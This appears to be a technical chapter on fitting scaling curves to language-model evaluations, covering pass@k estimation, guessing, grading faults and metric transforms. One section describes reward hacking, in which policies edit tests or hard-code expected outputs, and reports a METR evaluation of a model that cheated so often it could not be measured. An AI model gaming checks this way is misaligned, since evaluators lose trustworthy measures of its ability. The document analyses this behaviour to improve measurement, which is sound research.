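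Grading faults that are more common among hard problems also change the shape of the curve. A policy learns to solve easy problems first, where its score is accurate, and then harder ones, where the checker rejects more of its correct answers. The curve therefore flattens early, even if training is still helping. Researchers can check for this by reading the answers to problems that the strongest checkpoints consistently fail.

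Lucky guesses have the opposite effect on the score. On multiple-choice questions with four options, a policy that knows nothing but always picks an answer scores 25% on average. If g is the chance that a guess is right, then

measured pass rate = g + (1 − g) · share of questions the policy can answer

When accuracy on such a test rises from 30% to 40%, the share of questions the policy can answer without guessing rises from about 7% to 20%. That share triples, although the measured score rises by only a third. Constant guessing raises both R₀ and A but, like evenly spread faults, leaves B and C_mid unchanged. Questions that require a written number or a working program usually have a floor close to zero.

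The same errors affect a fit to the error rate differently. Guessing multiplies the error rate by 1 − g, which shifts Tan and colleagues' line on logarithmic axes without changing its slope. Faulty problems add a floor to the error rate, which bends the line. If training halves the true error rate from 40% to 20% and 10% of the problems are faulty, the measured error rate falls from 46% to 28%, a drop of 39% instead of 50%. If the fitted law has no floor, learning will look less efficient than it is.

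Training can also change how often a policy guesses. Suppose a policy can answer 40% of the questions on a four-option test and at first leaves the rest blank. If the reward treats a blank and a wrong answer alike, reinforcement learning favors guessing. Once the policy guesses at random on the remaining questions, its expected score rises to 55%, although it has learned nothing about the subject. Plotting the share of blank or unreadable answers at each checkpoint makes this gain visible.

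### Answers that cheat the checker

Reinforcement learning rewards any answer that passes the training check, however the policy produced it. In a programming task, for example, a policy might edit the tests or write code that returns the expected outputs without solving the problem. If the evaluation has the same weakness as the training check, the pass rate goes up while the policy's ability to solve problems stays the same.

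A June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much the scoring of such answers can matter. METR (2026), an organization that tests advanced AI systems, tried to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long people take, at which the model succeeds half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a test suite of over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had evaluated using the same agent software, and the result depended heavily on how it detected and counted the cheating. R&D World gives the estimates under three rules.

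| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | About 11.3 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours |

Estimates from the same set of attempts differed by a factor of more than 20, and METR didn't consider any of them a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts removed data from some of the most informative tasks, as Transformer notes, and left an interval too wide to be useful.

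A time horizon is more sensitive than a plain pass rate, because a few successes on long tasks can change it substantially. In a scaling fit, the greater danger is that cheating becomes more common as training continues. Suppose a policy's pass rate without cheating is 50%, 56%, 59% and 60% at four checkpoints, each with ten times the compute of the last. If cheating adds 0, 1, 3 and 6 percentage points, the measured rates are 50%, 57%, 62% and 66%. The measured rate still seems to have plenty of room to rise, even though the rate without cheating has almost levelled off.

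A researcher should choose a rule for scoring attempts that involve cheating before looking at the results, and apply it to every checkpoint. Counting detected cheating as failure is a sensible default, although it can underrate a policy that could have solved the problem without cheating. Fitting a second curve with cheating counted as success shows how much the conclusion depends on the rule. Discarding these attempts is risky because each checkpoint may cheat on different problems, so the points on the curve would measure accuracy on different sets of problems.

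None of these rules helps with undetected cheating. A second checker that the policy never trained against can catch some of it, and so can reading a random sample of passing answers from each checkpoint, including late ones, when the policy has had the most practice at exploiting the check.

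## Fitting to pass@k

Two policies with the same pass rate can have very different pass@k, because pass@k depends on how success rates vary between problems as well as on their average. Fitting a curve to pass@k also requires choosing k, and the trend can rise at one value of k and fall at another.

### Estimating pass@k

On a single problem i, pass@k depends only on k and the success rate p_i:

pass_i@k = 1 − (1 − p_i)^k

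Nobody knows the success rates exactly, so researchers sample n answers to each problem and count the number c that pass. The usual estimator comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), who published it in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*:

estimate of pass_i@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of possible groups of k answers from n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of those groups that contain only failures. The formula therefore gives the share of groups that include at least one correct answer. If 2 of 10 answers pass and k = 3, then 56 of the 120 groups contain only failures, and the estimate is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%.

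Substituting c/n for p_i in the first formula underestimates pass@k on average. Take a problem with a 50% success rate and two sampled answers. The true pass@2 is 75%. The substitution gives 0%, 75% or 100% for zero, one or two correct answers, so its expected value is 62.5%. The estimator above gives 0%, 100% or 100%, so its expected value is 75%.

The estimator needs at least k answers per problem, and it gets noisier as k approaches n, the number of answers sampled. At k = n, it is 1 if any answer passed and 0 otherwise. For a problem with a 1% success rate and 100 sampled answers, the variance formulas derived in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan et al., 2025) give a standard error of 1 percentage point for pass@1 and 48 points for pass@100. Averaging over 100 such problems still leaves a standard error of about 5 points for pass@100.

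Averaging over problems, which gives the benchmark's pass@k, has to come last. If two problems have success rates of 50% and zero, the average is 25%. Putting 25% into the formula gives a pass@10 of 94%, but the true value is 50%, because no number of attempts will solve the second problem. Pooling the samples first overstates pass@k whenever k is above 1 and the problems differ in difficulty.

### Why failures can follow a power law

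On a single problem where each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially with k. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown et al., 2024) found that the failure rate falls much more slowly across whole benchmarks, with −log(pass@k) falling as a power of k. This quantity is almost equal to the failure rate, 1 − pass@k, once most problems are solved.

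Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained the difference. They checked individual problems in Brown and colleagues' data and found that the failure rate on each fell exponentially, as expected. The power law appears only in the average, and it comes from the hardest problems. After k attempts, a policy has probably solved the problems with success rates well above 1/k, so most of the remaining failures come from problems with lower rates. How fast the benchmark's failure rate falls depends on how many such problems there are.

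Their theorem makes this exact. Let f(p) be the density of success rates across problems. If f behaves like a · p^(b−1) near p = 0, for some positive a and b, then for large k

−log(pass@k) ≈ a · Γ(b) · k^(−b)

where Γ is the gamma function, a constant once b is fixed. The proof starts from the average failure rate:

1 − pass@k = ∫ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp

For large k, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp), which is tiny unless p is around 1/k or smaller. Only the density near zero matters, so a · p^(b−1) can replace f:

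1 − pass@k ≈ a ∫ e^(−kp) p^(b−1) dp

Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, finish with the substitution z = kp, which moves every k outside the integral:

1 − pass@k ≈ a · k^(−b) ∫ e^(−z) z^(b−1) dz = a · Γ(b) · k^(−b)

The last integral is the definition of Γ(b). Schaeffer and colleagues also proved that, conversely, under mild conditions, a benchmark that follows a power law with exponent b must have a density proportional to p^(b−1) near zero.

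If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then b = 1, and ten times as many attempts cut the failure rate to about a tenth. With more hard problems, the failure rate falls more slowly. For the density 0.5 · p^(−0.5), it is about 8.9% after 100 attempts and 0.9% after 10,000, so a tenfold cut takes a hundred times as many attempts.

The exponent therefore describes a model and a benchmark together. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that power laws are common partly because benchmark designers aim for a spread of difficulty, and partly because researchers pay more attention to results with a neat pattern. In their data, the failure rate fell faster than any power law when attackers tried to get forbidden answers from Llama 3 8B. Every prompt succeeded within the allowed number of attempts, so there were no very hard prompts to slow the fall in the average. If some problems are impossible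 for the model, the failure rate instead levels off above zero. A power law also can't continue forever on a real benchmark, because the number of problems is finite. At large enough k, the hardest solvable problem accounts for most of the remaining decline, which becomes exponential again.

### Predicting pass@k from fewer attempts

Measuring pass@1,000 directly takes at least 1,000 answers per problem at every checkpoint. Kazdan and colleagues tried to predict it from far fewer. They found several faults in the usual earlier method, which estimated pass@k for small k and extended a straight line on logarithmic axes. Ordinary regression assumes that the points on the line are independent and have equal variances, but these points all come from the same samples and have different variances. The benchmark may also not follow a power law, or may follow one only at large k.

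A made-up failure rate of 0.5/k + 0.05/k^0.2 illustrates the last fault. The first term dominates at small k and the second at large k. A straight line on log-log axes through the values at k = 1 and k = 10 predicts that 0.2% of problems will remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts, but the formula gives 1.3%, about seven times as many.

Schaeffer and colleagues had already proposed an alternative that fits a distribution to the problems' success rates and calculates pass@k from it. On synthetic data with a known exponent, this method cut the relative error in the exponent by about a factor of ten compared with regression. Kazdan and colleagues criticize two of its steps. The method sorts the estimated success rates into bins, which distorted the fitted distribution and gave too much weight to hard problems. It also sets the distribution's upper limit with a formula meant for a different distribution.

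Their own method models the success rates with a beta distribution, a flexible family on the interval from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. If a problem has received n attempts, the model gives the probability of each possible number of successes. The fit picks the α and β that make the observed counts most likely, and pass@k follows from

pass@k = 1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β)

where B is the beta function. No binning is necessary, and a problem with no successes in ten attempts counts as evidence of a low success rate rather than a rate of zero. For large k the prediction is a power law with exponent α.

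The method also spends attempts unevenly. Each new attempt goes to the problem with the fewest successes so far, and ties go to the problem with the fewest attempts. Kazdan and colleagues support this with a calculation for a simpler estimator, whose variance is lowest when the number of attempts at a problem is proportional to

√(p · (1 − p)^(2k−1))

This expression peaks at p = 1/(2k). The most useful problems for predicting pass@1,000 are therefore those the policy solves about once in 2,000 attempts.

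They tested the methods on mathematics, programming and harmful requests, with 10,000 recorded attempts per problem to supply the true values. Their predictions were the closest overall. The binned method gave values that were too low at large k, and regression sometimes predicted pass rates above 100%. The comparison may be unfair to regression, though, because the regression as the paper writes it makes pass@k itself a power of k, which can exceed 100%. Brown and colleagues' law instead makes −log(pass@k) a power of k, which keeps pass@k from exceeding 100%.

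In one synthetic test with 64 problems and only 256 attempts in total, the typical error in pass@1,000 was about 17 percentage points for the binned method and 0.4 for the beta fit, both with even sampling. Uneven sampling lowered the beta fit's error to 0.2 points. But the test favors the beta fit, because its success rates were uniformly distributed and the uniform distribution is a special case of the beta. On real data, the researchers found it hard to isolate the benefit of uneven sampling. They also warn that more samples can't correct an error in the assumed distribution, and that the method assumes independent attempts. It therefore doesn't cover a model that learns from its earlier failures.

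### Pre-training compute and the choice of k

*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* examines how k affects a compute fit. It concerns pre-training only, with eight Pythia models of 14 million to 12 billion parameters and checkpoints across about five orders of magnitude of compute. For each k, the study fits

−log(pass@k) = E₀ + C₀ / C^α

to results on 128 grade-school mathematics problems. C is pre-training compute, E₀ is the level that remains at unlimited compute, and α is the exponent (unrelated to the beta distribution's α).

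At k = 1, E₀ is about 2, so the fitted curve levels off at a pass rate of e^(−2), or 14%. By k = 100, E₀ is about zero, and the curve approaches 100%. The exponent rises from 0.12 at k = 1 to 0.375 at k = 10,000, so ten times as much compute removes 24% of the reducible part of −log(pass@k) at k = 1 and 58% at k = 10,000. Depending on k, the same models thus seem either to approach a low ceiling or to improve steadily without one.

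A steeper curve was not easier to extrapolate. The researchers fitted the lower-compute checkpoints and predicted the highest-compute one. For k = 1 and k = 100, the relative error settled at about 10% once the fit included checkpoints within two orders of magnitude of the target's compute. For k = 10,000, the error didn't settle until the fit included checkpoints within one and a half orders of magnitude, and the researchers report only that it settled below 100%.

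These relative errors are hard to compare because they are measured on −log(pass@k) rather than pass@k. If the true pass@k is 10%, a relative error of 10% means predicting 8% or 13%. If the true pass@k is 99%, predicting 98% is a relative error of 100%. A forecast at large k can therefore have a large relative error and still be only a percentage point or two off.

The study also replaced compute with the average probability that a model gives to a reference solution. The forecasts were about as accurate overall, but the fitted parameters were much more stable. They stayed close to their final values even when the fit used only models with about five orders of magnitude less compute than the target.

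In these experiments, more pre-training raised pass@k at small and large k alike. Reinforcement learning doesn't always do so.

### The dispute over reinforcement learning

Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models had higher pass@1, but the starting models solved more of the problems at large k, where pass@k is often called coverage. This suggested that reinforcement learning makes a model better at producing answers it could already find, and may even narrow the range of problems it can solve. *ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) reported that prolonged training instead gave a model wider coverage than it started with.

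Pass@1 and coverage can move in opposite directions. Suppose, for example, that a benchmark has two equal halves. Before training, the policy solves problems in the easier half on 50% of attempts and problems in the harder half on 2%. After training, the rates are 90% and 0.1%.

| Attempts per problem (k) | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26% | 51% | 64% | 86% | 99.7% | 100% |
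| After training | 45% | 50% | 51% | 53% | 61% | 82% |

Training raises pass@1 from 26% to 45% but lowers pass@256 from 99.7% to 61%. The starting policy has the higher pass@k from k = 4 onwards. At k = 256, the easier half of the problems contributes 50 points before and after training, so the whole fall comes from the harder half. The same run would look successful in a curve fitted to pass@1 and harmful in one fitted to pass@256.

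The trained policy can still solve the harder problems, though. With 10,000 attempts per problem, both policies would solve nearly everything. A lower pass@256 shows only that some solutions have become rarer.

This kind of change also makes predictions from a beta distribution less reliable, because the distribution fits two separate clusters of success rates badly. Even with the exact success rates from the example, a maximum-likelihood beta fit gives a pass@256 of about 94% before training and 79% after. The fit correctly predicts a fall, but of 15 points instead of 38. A team that uses predicted values should also measure pass@k directly at the first and last checkpoints.

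Cheng and colleagues report both patterns in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B on 48,000 mathematics problems. Before and after training, they sampled 1,024 answers to every problem in six benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond, which has multiple-choice science questions, and BoxNet, in which the model plans how to move boxes to their targets.

| Benchmark | Qwen, pass@1 | Qwen, pass@1,024 | Gemma, pass@1 | Gemma, pass@1,024 |
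|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0 → 87.1% | 97.8 → 96.6% | 81.3 → 82.7% | 94.8 → 94.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7 → 33.5% | 90.0 → 83.3% | 24.4 → 27.8% | 80.0 → 76.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0 → 24.0% | 76.7 → 83.3% | 18.1 → 20.5% | 66.7 → 60.0% |
| CodeContests | 19.7 → 25.8% | 63.1 → 63.7% | 23.3 → 21.2% | 55.7 → 54.9% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 36.7 → 46.0% | 100 → 97.5% | 39.0 → 38.6% | 97.0 → 97.5% |
| BoxNet | 3.8 → 9.9% | 34.0 → 51.0% | 9.1 → 7.3% | 16.0 → 30.0% |

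Qwen's pass@1 rose on every benchmark, but its pass@1,024 rose on three and fell on three. Both metrics rose on BoxNet. Gemma's BoxNet results were the reverse of the two-halves example, with lower pass@1 and higher coverage. The results also depended on the training data. After Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training set, the model's pass@1,024 reached 67% on BoxNet but fell to 60.5% on CodeContests, below the starting model's score.

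### Rare successes and lucky answers

Some of these changes rest on very little evidence. Each AIME set has 30 problems, and Qwen's coverage on AIME 2024 fell from 27 problems to 25. In 1,024 attempts per problem, the starting model had solved one of the two lost problems three times and the other once, while the trained model solved neither. On AIME 2025, coverage rose from 23 problems to 25, and one of the two gains came from a single correct answer. Neither change is statistically significant (p = 0.5 for each). The trained model may still be able to solve the two lost problems, since zero successes in 1,024 attempts is compatible with a success rate as high as 0.29% at the 95% level.

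Other changes are too large to be due to chance. After training, Gemma still solved all 16 BoxNet problems it had solved before, and 14 new ones. If gains and losses were equally likely, 14 gains and no losses would be very improbable. On one of the new problems, its successes rose from 0 to 749 in 1,024 attempts. The other 13 gains are less certain because those problems had only 262 successes in total. Pass@1 fell because the trained model solved the original 16 problems less often.

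One CodeContests problem shows an equally clear loss. It asks for the sum of the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The starting Qwen model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, and at least one of its correct programs sorted the list first. After training on mathematics and programming, none of the 1,024 programs finished in time. Over the whole benchmark, the trained model lost 22 problems and gained 12. A split this uneven could arise by chance about 12% of the time, so the net fall in coverage is uncertain.

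A further objection is that, with enough attempts, a model can reach a correct final answer through bad reasoning or a guess. Wen and colleagues (2026) showed that comparisons of coverage can change if an attempt must also have correct reasoning to count as a success. The size of the problem depends on the answer format. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a policy that guessed at random would solve 64% of the problems within 1,024 attempts.

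Guessing inflates pass@k even more on multiple-choice questions. With four options, random guessing gives a pass@4 of 68%, and the starting Qwen model scored 69% on GPQA-Diamond. At k = 16, guessing would reach 99%. The trained model's lower coverage at large k may only mean that it repeats the same wrong option more consistently, which is weak evidence about its knowledge of science. BoxNet plans and computer programs are much harder to get right by accident, so gains and losses on those tasks are better evidence.

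Cheng and colleagues also offer a theory of how training can raise or lower coverage. They model each answer as choosing a strategy and then executing it, and assume that an attempt succeeds exactly when the strategy is valid. Training on one set of problems changes how often the policy picks each strategy on others. At k = 1,024, if training removes every valid strategy on at least 20% of problems, and the starting policy had a success rate above 0.29% on at least 95% of all problems, their theorem implies that the starting policy's coverage is more than 10 percentage points higher than the trained policy's. If training instead raises the success rate on enough problems from below about 0.02% to above 0.29%, coverage rises. The policy doesn't need to learn a new strategy in either case, so wider coverage does not prove that it has gained new abilities.

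The researchers looked for new strategies directly by having a language model group answers by method. On 240 questions, the average number of distinct methods in up to 16 answers per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method absent from the starting model's 16 answers to the same question. Sixteen answers are too few to show that a method is new, because a method the starting model uses 5% of the time would be missing from 44% of samples that size.

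The training method can also affect coverage. *Don't Let Gains FADE* compares different ways of weighting correct and incorrect answers during training. Methods that put extra weight on suppressing incorrect answers raised pass@1 quickly, but pass@100 later dropped. A fall in coverage may therefore result from one training recipe rather than from reinforcement learning in general.

### When problems share a budget

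Using pass@k assumes that every problem gets k attempts and that there is a way to recognize a correct answer. In practice, a user may have a fixed number of attempts to share among many problems and stop working on a problem once it is solved. For this case, Meir and colleagues propose coverage@cost, the expected number of distinct problems solved for a given total number of attempts.

Coverage@cost depends on the order of the attempts. Retrying each problem until it is solved can use most of the budget on a few hard ones. If the benchmark follows a power law in k with an exponent below 1, the average number of attempts needed per problem is infinite in theory, and each increase in the budget brings smaller returns. Meir and colleagues prove that it is better to cycle through the unsolved problems, trying each once per round.

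Which of the two policies from the earlier example solves more problems depends on which of these two strategies the user follows. Suppose the user has a budget of 10,000 attempts and a very large supply of problems, half easy and half hard. If the user stays with each problem until it is solved, the policy solves about 385 problems before training and about 20 after. If the user tries each problem once and moves on, it solves about 2,600 before training and 4,500 after.

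## Transforming a bounded metric before fitting

A pass rate or win rate must stay between 0 and 100%, so its scaling curve has to bend. A transform applies a function to each score, chosen to turn the expected curve into a straight line. A line has only two parameters to fit, and it's easy to see whether the points follow it. But each transform assumes a particular curve, including the level at which it flattens, and any forecast made by extending the line depends on that assumption.

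### What each transform makes straight

In the table, R is the score as a fraction, C is compute, and logarithms are natural. Each curve becomes a straight line when plotted against log C.

| Transform | Vertical axis | Curve that becomes a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Log error rate | log(1 − R) | R = 1 − D / C^B |
| Log of negative log accuracy | log(−log R) | R = exp(−a / C^b) |
| Logit | log(R / (1 − R)) | R = 1 / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B) |
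| Rescaled logit | log((R − R₀) / (A − R)) | R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B) |

Tan and colleagues used the log error rate. The corresponding power law gives an error rate above 100% at very low compute and has no floor at high compute. If the true asymptote is 64.5%, the log error rate can't fall below log 0.355, or −1.04, so the supposedly straight line flattens as it approaches that value.

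Negative log accuracy, −log R, is close to the error rate at high accuracy but grows without limit as accuracy approaches zero. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) modelled it as a power law in pre-training compute. They rejected a plain power law for accuracy because, on some tests, measured accuracy curved upwards at low compute and downwards at higher compute. Their formula gives an S-shaped accuracy curve that is steepest at 1/e, or about 37%, whereas the plain logit's curve is steepest at 50%.

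Both the logit and negative log accuracy assume a floor of zero and a ceiling of 100%. Multiple-choice tests break the assumption about the floor, so Krajewski and colleagues first rescaled those scores:

R′ = (R − chance) / (1 − chance)

This rescaling removes the contribution of lucky guesses, but the chance level isn't always the score expected from random guessing. One estimate, the average score of ten very small models, was 21.5% on ARC-Challenge and 30.4% on SciQ, although a random guess among four options would score 25%. Rescaling also enlarges the noise. On PIQA, where chance was 53%, it more than doubles every error. A score below chance becomes negative, so it has no logarithm.

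The R₀ in the rescaled logit is the policy's starting score, which is usually higher than the chance level.

### Why the rescaled logit needs the asymptote

Under the log-sigmoid law that Khatri and colleagues fitted, the share of the total gain that a policy has made is

s = (R − R₀) / (A − R₀) = 1 / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Dividing s by 1 − s gives

s / (1 − s) = (C / C_mid)^B

and taking logarithms gives

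log(s / (1 − s)) = B · log C − B · log C_mid

This is an exact straight line with slope B that crosses zero at C_mid. The left side equals log((R − R₀) / (A − R)), so calculating it requires A, which is often the number the researcher wants to find.

The next table uses a noiseless synthetic curve with A = 0.645 and B = 1.7, the values from Khatri and colleagues' longest run, and an assumed R₀ of 0.30. The last three columns show the rescaled logit with A set correctly, set 0.02 too high, and set to 1.

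| Compute | Pass rate | A = 0.645 | A = 0.665 | A = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ × C_mid | 33.0% | −2.36 | −2.42 | −3.11 |
| ½ × C_mid | 38.1% | −1.18 | −1.25 | −2.03 |
| C_mid | 47.3% | 0.00 | −0.11 | −1.12 |
| 2 × C_mid | 56.4% | 1.18 | 0.96 | −0.50 |
| 4 × C_mid | 61.5% | 2.36 | 1.84 | −0.20 |
| 8 × C_mid | 63.5% | 3.54 | 2.42 | −0.08 |

With the correct asymptote A, every doubling of compute adds 1.18 to the transformed score. With A = 0.665, the steps shrink from 1.17 to 0.58, and with A = 1 they shrink from 1.08 to 0.12. Setting A too high therefore bends the line downwards, mostly at high compute. Setting it too low bends the line upwards, and the transform fails for any score above A, which is why the last row has no value with A = 0.63.

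The bend is hard to see in early data. If a researcher fits straight lines to the first four rows, extends them to 8 × C_mid, and converts the results back to pass rates, the correct A gives a forecast of 63.5%. Setting A to 0.665 gives 65.1%, although the line has an R² of 0.9996 on the four points. Setting A to 1 gives 86%, and the R² is still 0.986. Many researchers would accept that fit, even though the forecast is 22 points too high.

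The researcher could instead try many values of A and keep the one that gives the straightest line. That amounts to fitting the log-sigmoid law with A as a free parameter, and it needs the same late data to determine A. A wrong R₀ also distorts the curve, but at low compute. If R₀ is set to zero, the transformed curve starts flat and only gradually approaches the right slope.

### What a transform does to errors

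If a policy passes n independent attempts with probability p, the variance of its measured pass rate is p(1 − p)/n. A transform multiplies small errors by its own slope. The logit has slope 1/(p(1 − p)), so its variance is approximately

[1 / (p(1 − p))]² · p(1 − p)/n = 1 / (n · p(1 − p))

The same reasoning gives the errors for the other transforms. The table shows approximate standard errors for 1,000 attempts.

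| Transform | Approximate variance | p = 5% | p = 50% | p = 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log error rate | p / (n(1 − p)) | 0.007 | 0.032 | 0.315 |
| Log of negative log accuracy | (1 − p) / (n · p · (log p)²) | 0.046 | 0.046 | 0.316 |
| Logit | 1 / (n · p(1 − p)) | 0.145 | 0.063 | 0.318 |

All three are imprecise near 100%. The small error of the log error rate at 5% is no advantage, because that scale compresses the range from 0 to 5% into an interval 0.05 wide.

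Ordinary regression weights every point equally, so the noisiest logits influence the line too much. Weighting each point by n · p(1 − p) corrects this. For the same n, a point at 99% then has about 4% of the weight of a point at 50%.

For the rescaled logit, the points to distrust lie near R₀ and A, even if these are far from 0 and 1. Its standard error is

SE(R) · (A − R₀) / ((R − R₀)(A − R))

where SE(R) is the standard error of the pass rate. On the synthetic curve, a standard error of 0.4 percentage points becomes 0.05 at C_mid and 0.42 at 8 × C_mid, so the later point deserves about 80 times less weight. At 16 × C_mid the true pass rate is only 0.3 points below A, and noise alone would push more than a fifth of the measurements above it, where the transform is undefined.

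Scores of exactly 0 or 1 have an infinite logit and need a rule. With 100 attempts, a policy whose true pass rate is 99% gets a perfect score 37% of the time. Dropping the perfect scores would bias the fit, because the remaining ones average only 98.4%. A common rule adds half a pass and half a failure to the count c at every point:

log((c + ½) / (n − c + ½))

This turns 100 passes out of 100 into 5.3 and 1,000 out of 1,000 into 7.6. The difference comes entirely from the number of attempts, so a fitted line that depends on such points is fragile.

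Krajewski and colleagues handled noise at the low end by leaving out runs that scored less than 5 percentage points above chance. A cut-off like this makes the bottom of the curve look higher than it is, because it keeps weak models that cleared the threshold by luck and drops equally weak ones that didn't.

### Fitting a curve to untransformed scores

Khatri and colleagues fitted the log-sigmoid curve directly to pass rates, without transforming them first. This needs no special rule for scores of 0 or 1 or for scores above the asymptote, and it can estimate A and R₀ together with the other parameters. However, it requires a numerical search, such as their grid search, instead of a simple formula.

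The two approaches also weight errors differently. Suppose one checkpoint scores 50.5% where the curve predicts 50%, and another scores 99.5% where it predicts 99%. A fit to the pass rates weights these misses equally. On the logit scale, the second miss is 35 times as large as the first.

Unweighted fitting is wrong on either scale if sampling noise is the only error. Pass rates near 0 or 1 are more precise than those in the middle, so they need more weight in a fit to untransformed scores, but their logits are less precise, so they need less weight in a logit fit. A binomial likelihood fit uses the pass counts directly. It finds the curve that makes the observed counts most probable, which weights each point according to its sampling noise. It ignores differences between repeated training runs, however, and will understate the uncertainty if these are larger than the sampling noise.

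A transform is still useful for plotting, because a bend in the transformed points shows where an assumption fails. For forecasting a bounded score, fitting the curve directly is usually safer, unless outside evidence establishes the floor and the ceiling.

### Averaging before or after the transform

A benchmark score is an average over problems. A researcher can average the success rates and then transform the result, or transform each problem's success rate and then average. In this example, training appears to help under one method but not the other.

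| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on problem 1 | 90% | 80% |
| Success rate on problem 2 | 1% | 2% |
| Average pass rate | 45.5% | 41.0% |
| Log of the average pass rate | −0.79 | −0.89 |
| Average of the log pass rates | −2.36 | −2.07 |

The average pass rate falls because problem 1 lost 10 points and problem 2 gained only one. The average of the logs rises because doubling a success rate of 1% is a larger change on a log scale than cutting 90% by a ninth. The average pass rate is the better metric for someone who will ask for one answer to each problem. The average log is better for detecting early progress on hard problems, which barely changes the average pass rate.

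In its 2023 GPT-4 report, OpenAI averaged the logs of the pass rates on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. According to Krajewski and colleagues, OpenAI fitted a power law to smaller models and forecast this average from about a thousandth of the compute. OpenAI also noted that performance on individual problems could fall as models grew, even though the average followed a smooth trend.

There is a mathematical reason to take logs first. Suppose that on each problem i the success rate follows

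−log p_i = a_i / C^b

with its own a_i but the same exponent b. The average of −log p_i is then exactly a power law with exponent b, whatever the mix of difficulties. The negative log of the average pass rate generally is not. If the exponents differ, the average of the logs is a sum of power laws, and the problems that improve most slowly dominate it at high compute.

This metric fails when no attempt solves a problem, because that problem's log pass rate is minus infinity, and so is the average. If a problem has a true success rate of 0.1%, 100 attempts will all fail about 90% of the time. Researchers can take more samples, add a small amount to every count, or exclude the hardest problems, but the exclusions must not depend on which problems the large model solves.

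Krajewski and colleagues average first and then take the log. Their metric and the one in the GPT-4 report can both be called "log pass rate", but in the example theirs starts at −0.79 and the GPT-4 report's starts at −2.36. Coefficients fitted to one metric do not apply to the other.

### Comparing forms on the same data

Two recent studies tested several curves on the same benchmarks. Both used pre-training compute as the scaling variable, so they are indirect evidence about curves for post-training.

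Krajewski and colleagues trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and measured them on twelve benchmarks. They fitted each curve to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ floating-point operations and predicted the results of runs up to 6.7 times larger. Their two-parameter law for negative log accuracy was off by 2.0 percentage points on average, compared with 2.5 points for a six-parameter "broken" power law, which allows one smooth change of slope.

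The two-parameter law was closer on six benchmarks and the broken law on the other six. The two-parameter law had the lower average error because its largest errors were smaller. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, it missed by 5.6 points and the broken law by 8.1. On ARC-Easy, the errors were 1.9 and 5.6 points. The researchers also removed more low-scoring runs when fitting the two-parameter law, so the two laws were not fitted to exactly the same points.

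Krajewski and colleagues then compared the simple and broken laws with an older two-step method, which predicts the model's loss from compute and then accuracy from the loss. The average errors were 1.5 points for the simple law, 2.0 for the broken law, and 4.4 and 4.7 for two versions of the two-step method. They attribute the two-step method's larger errors to mistakes in the first step that carry over into the second. The broken law fit the training points most closely, with an average R² of 0.993 compared with 0.986 for the simple law, but it predicted less well than the simple law.

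An appendix adds a ceiling to the simple law:

−log R = a / C^b + E

The accuracy now levels off at exp(−E). The fitted ceiling was 100% on seven of the twelve benchmarks and a plausible 90% to 95% on three. But it was only 77.6% on WinoGrande and 51% on WebQS, where all the fitted models were far from a perfect score. Krajewski and colleagues consider these two values unlikely to be correct. Even so, the WebQS ceiling reduced the average prediction error from 1.7 points to 0.3, so a good forecast over a short range is weak evidence that the fitted ceiling is correct.

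For programming problems, they extended the law to pass@k:

log(−log R) = c₀ + c₁ log C + c₂ log k + c₃ log C · log k

The last term lets additional attempts help more as pre-training compute increases. When fitted to HumanEval results from smaller runs with at most 32 attempts, the law missed the remaining results by 2.8 points on average.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, asked how well the best post-trained models perform for a given amount of pre-training compute. They fitted a sigmoid to the 98th percentile of untransformed scores across thousands of public models on six benchmarks. This sigmoid is the log-sigmoid law in different notation. They compared it with a single constant, a separate constant for each range of compute, and an I-spline, which is a flexible increasing curve.

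The researchers fitted each curve to models from one period and tested it on models from the next. If the curve is right, 98% of the new scores should lie at or below it. The table shows the average gap between the actual share and 98%.

| Curve | Gap in the fitting period | Gap in the next period |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 4.1 points | 3.6 points |
| Constant for each range of compute | 1.7 points | 2.8 points |
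| I-spline | 1.8 points | 2.4 points |
| Sigmoid | 1.8 points | 2.2 points |

The sigmoid did as well as the more flexible spline, which suggests that the extra flexibility was unnecessary. However, Zhang and colleagues tested only within the range of compute that both periods covered, so the result supports the curve's shape more than its asymptote. The parameters also changed over time, even though the shape was suitable. On the hardest level of MATH, a mathematics benchmark, newer models kept exceeding the old curve.

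Percentiles are easier to transform than averages because the logit preserves order. The 98th percentile of the logits is the logit of the 98th percentile, so, unlike with an average, it doesn't matter whether you apply the logit before or after computing the percentile.

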